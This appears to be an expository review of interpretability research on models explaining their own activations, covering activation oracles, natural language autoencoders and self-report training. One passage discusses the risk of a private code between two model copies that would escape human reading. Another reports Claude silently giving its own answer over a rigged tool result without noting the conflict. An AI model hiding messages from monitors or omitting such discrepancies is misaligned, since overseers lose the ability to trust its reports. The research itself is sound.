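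A model whose activations differ from the target's needs a projection, a matrix that converts the target's vectors into a form the model can use. For Llama-3.1-70B, learning the projection in advance raised the score on unseen features from 63.9 to 74.1, and on whole activations from 12.6 to 33.8. Qwen started with a random projection, so the table probably understates how well it could do.

The same problem affects the results on data efficiency. With 0.8% of the training features, or 1,024 per layer, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final performance on four measures, while Qwen reached 24% to 66%. Some of Qwen's examples must have gone into learning the translation. The saving is still valuable to researchers because good labels are expensive and a copy of the target is free to use.

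### Blocks of layers, but no single heads

These explainers describe the residual stream. In the patching task, each block covered nine layers of Qwen or eight of Llama. The residual stream at "Rome" is a sum of contributions from many heads and feed-forward layers, so correctly predicting "Italy" doesn't identify which of them supplied the information. Similarly, the description "city names" covers what a direction responds to, but not which component wrote it.

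Li and colleagues report in a footnote that they tried features from other components in early experiments, but explainers struggled to reproduce the explanations. They suspect that a vector has to enter the explainer at the same type of location it came from. The embedding layer is part of the residual stream, so it suits residual-stream vectors. A query from an attention head would fit less well because, in Llama-3.1-8B, it has 128 numbers and a residual-stream vector has 4,096.

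The explainers also made little use of the layer number. When the researchers removed it from the question about a feature, 77% of the tokens in the description stayed the same, and 75% stayed the same when they gave a false number. An explainer can therefore describe a feature well without knowing which layer it is in.

### Is this self-knowledge?

Li and colleagues define a model as having privileged access if training it to explain its own computations works better than training another model to explain them. By that definition, their results support privileged access in all three tasks, though closely related models can explain the computations equally well.

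Singh and colleagues accept the advantage but attribute it to the architecture. A model necessarily works with its own representations, while any other model must first learn to translate them. On this view, the result doesn't require a special capacity for introspection. Llama-3-8B's scores fit this explanation well. The setup does too, because every explainer received the same vector, so the copy had no extra access to it and was only better at reading it.

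The explanation works less well for the hint task, where there was no vector to translate. A copy has a simpler advantage in that task because it tends to give the same answers as the target.

The researchers insert the vector at the bottom of the explainer, so every layer can process it. The explainer may therefore describe a state from a late layer that the same model could not report on its own, because too few layers would remain to process it.

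Fine-tuning changes the explainer, but its target is a frozen copy of the original model, so by the end it is describing the model it used to be. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense and say they use the term loosely. They think explaining the pretrained model is more useful than insisting on the strict sense. They also advise checking such descriptions against experiments on the network when much depends on them.

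A reliable description would be useful to a user even if it didn't count as self-knowledge. But the difference matters when the user asks the model a question in an ordinary chat, where nobody has saved the relevant vector and inserted it into the prompt. The scores in these experiments are therefore weak evidence of how accurate the reply will be.

### From SelfIE to activation oracles

Feeding a model its own activations is older than this training method. In 2024, Chen, Vondrick and Mao introduced SelfIE, which inserts a vector into a prompt such as "The meaning of the word 'v' is" and lets a model with no training for the task complete the sentence. Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun and colleagues, also 2024) is a broader framework for copying hidden states into prompts designed to extract information from them. The "untrained" row in the feature table shows SelfIE's results. These depend heavily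 on the vector's size, so Li and colleagues tried five sizes and kept the best description.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) trained models, called oracles, to answer any question about a set of activations. The prompt gives the layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question, and the researchers add one activation vector at each placeholder. The training tasks included answering questions about hidden instructions and predicting the text before or after the activation. In the tests, the oracle had to find information that wasn't in the text. An oracle is usually a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model it reads, as in Li's experiments.

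Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that current oracles make things up and give vague answers. Oracles are also hard to evaluate, since one might recover the original text from the activations and then answer from the text. The researchers improved the training in four ways, but capabilities rose only marginally. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that the transcript alone is enough to solve existing tests of this kind, and that models trained to describe activations often report their own knowledge rather than the target's. This risk is greatest when the two models are copies, because their knowledge is nearly the same.

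*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines another failure, in which fine-tuned oracles don't report particular concepts. Such a concept can still be present in the activation, so its absence from an oracle's description is weak evidence that it is absent from the activation.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) tested four oracles on models that had learned a secret word but never wrote it. The oracles' numerical statements of confidence carried no useful information. Sampling twenty answers and counting how many agreed gave a much better measure of confidence. If the experimenter could list the possible words in advance, having the oracle score each one worked better still. An oracle's account of its own certainty therefore needs the same kind of outside check as any other description a model gives of itself.

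### Translating activations without labelled answers

Li's explainers and the oracles learn from questions whose answers researchers already have. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to avoid this requirement at Anthropic. Their method uses two trained copies of the target. The verbaliser turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild $h$ from that text alone. Both learn to reduce the reconstruction error:

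$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2\big], \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(h)$$

Here AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. The trained systems recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

The formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so training could in principle produce a private code between the two copies. To prevent this, the researchers started the training with summaries of ordinary text and penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from that starting point. They found little sign of a code, since paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French hardly affected the reconstruction.

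To check whether an explanation captured something that Claude Opus 4.6 used, researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The explanation suggested that Claude planned to rhyme this with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words, then rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to Claude's residual stream. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

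Another case comes closer to describing components. A user gave Claude a calculation whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 while reading the problem and later attended back to that result instead of the tool's. If so, Claude could have accurately said "I used the answer I had already worked out", which in effect refers to the KV cache.

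An attribution graph largely confirmed the researchers' suggestion about attention, which they had based on explanations at several tokens. Each explanation described only a single residual-stream vector. The graph showed features for "ends with 91" on the original problem. It also showed that Claude drew on both results, but more strongly on its own.

The explanations also contain false statements. One explanation of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. But the researchers could check only claims about the text. Checking claims about Claude's reasoning usually requires another experiment. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, recommends reading the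 explanations for their themes and confirming them by other methods.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare using the verbaliser with asking the target model a follow-up question. When the target answers, it can draw new inferences from the whole conversation, whereas the verbaliser sees one activation and probably has less room to do so. The verbaliser may also report things that the target would hide. These are reasons to trust it more than the target's own account in some cases, and they depend on the verbaliser being separate from the target.

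### Reporting learned preferences

Some training experiments ask for a report without placing a vector in the prompt. Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), whose study Singh and colleagues describe as the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, taught GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people. Each person chose between items such as condos or refrigerators, which had five numerical attributes $a_k$. The researchers drew random importance weights $w_k$ between −100 and 100, so that a person preferred the item with the higher score:

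$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} w_k\, a_k$$

These are weights in a decision rule, not the network's own weights. The training data contained 5,000 choices but not the numbers $w_k$. If someone's weights were 80 for ceiling height and 20 for floor area, the models could learn this only from that person's choices.

The models' choices afterwards correlated with the random weights at 0.84 and 0.87. When the researchers asked in a new conversation how much each attribute mattered, the models' answers correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Models without this training couldn't guess the weights, so the question alone didn't provide enough information to infer them. Training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations between reports and weights to 0.74 and 0.75 for people left out of that training. It also raised the correlations for preferences the researchers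 hadn't taught, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

These results suggest that training can make a model's algorithmic self-accounts, such as "I gave ceiling height four times the weight of floor area", more accurate. They don't show that the model observes a decision while making it. Plunkett and colleagues point out that the model may also have stored a fact about the preference while learning the choices, and later recalled it. The reports concern stable tendencies, and the experiment doesn't link them to a head or a layer.

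### Training a model to notice injections

Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Training Introspective Behavior*, trained DeepSeek-7B on Lindsey's injection test. Before training, the model detected and named the injected concept in 1 of 240 trials, and it usually replied that it had no such ability. Fonseca Rivera then fine-tuned it using 40 concepts to write "I detect an injected thought about" and the concept's name, or to deny detecting anything when nothing was injected.

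On 20 new concepts, the trained model reported an injection 95% of the time at every strength. It named the right concept in 85% of trials at the weakest setting and in 55% at the strongest, where it often got stuck repeating "I detect". It made no false reports in 60 trials without an injection. However, those trials had no injected concept to vary, so they covered far fewer than 60 distinct cases.

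The injection changed only one position, the last token of the prompt, at layer 20 of 32. Both trained replies begin with "I", so the model chooses between "detect" and "do not detect" at a later position. Information about the injection can reach that position only through the cached keys and values in the layers above layer 20. Fine-tuning also changed only the attention matrices. So in this experiment attention must carry the signal to the reply, although the reply doesn't mention attention.

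The model reports detecting an injection before it names the concept, and the paper counts this order as evidence that the model recognised the injection internally. The model was trained to answer in that order, so the evidence is weaker here than in Lindsey's test of models without such training. Singh and colleagues report that a 2026 revision of the work reached 95.5% detection with no false positives in a version of Qwen2.5-32B. They leave such models out of their own tests because fine-tuning may install a mechanism for this one task. They also expect that training could teach a model to tell injections from unusual prompts, which the models they tested, without that training, failed to do.

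### Describing individual heads from their weights

Language models can already describe individual heads when given the weights of a small network. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 three transformers with four layers of six heads each, trained on Python code, romanised Japanese and English. Kundu removed the embeddings and didn't let Claude run the networks, so it could only do calculations on the weight matrices.

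Kundu had separately measured which heads copy from repeated text. Each network had one clear induction head, and Claude included it in its answer in all 15 runs. Without instructions on method, Claude multiplied each head's query and key matrices, did the same with its value and output matrices, and checked which earlier heads could feed into which later ones. This is essentially the analysis Elhage and colleagues introduced. Takehi and colleagues had earlier reported that GPT-6 Astra identified the copying heads exactly in three similar networks.

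Claude's answers also contained assumptions. It never found the strongest previous-token head in the Python network, because it had concluded that such heads must be in the first layer. It answered "English" all 15 times it was asked what the networks had been trained on.

In these experiments, Claude analyzed someone else's network with access to that network's weights. It can't see its own weights in a conversation. If researchers gave it a file of them, its analysis might be excellent, but another model with the same file could do the same analysis.

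No published study seems to have successfully trained a model to describe its own individual attention heads. An experiment could ablate one head at a time and train a copy of the model to predict the effect on each answer. The copy might memorise what each numbered head does, so the test should use heads left out of training. A different model should receive the same training for comparison. If the question gave only the head's number, the model could not answer correctly about a new head by reading an activation supplied by the experimenter.
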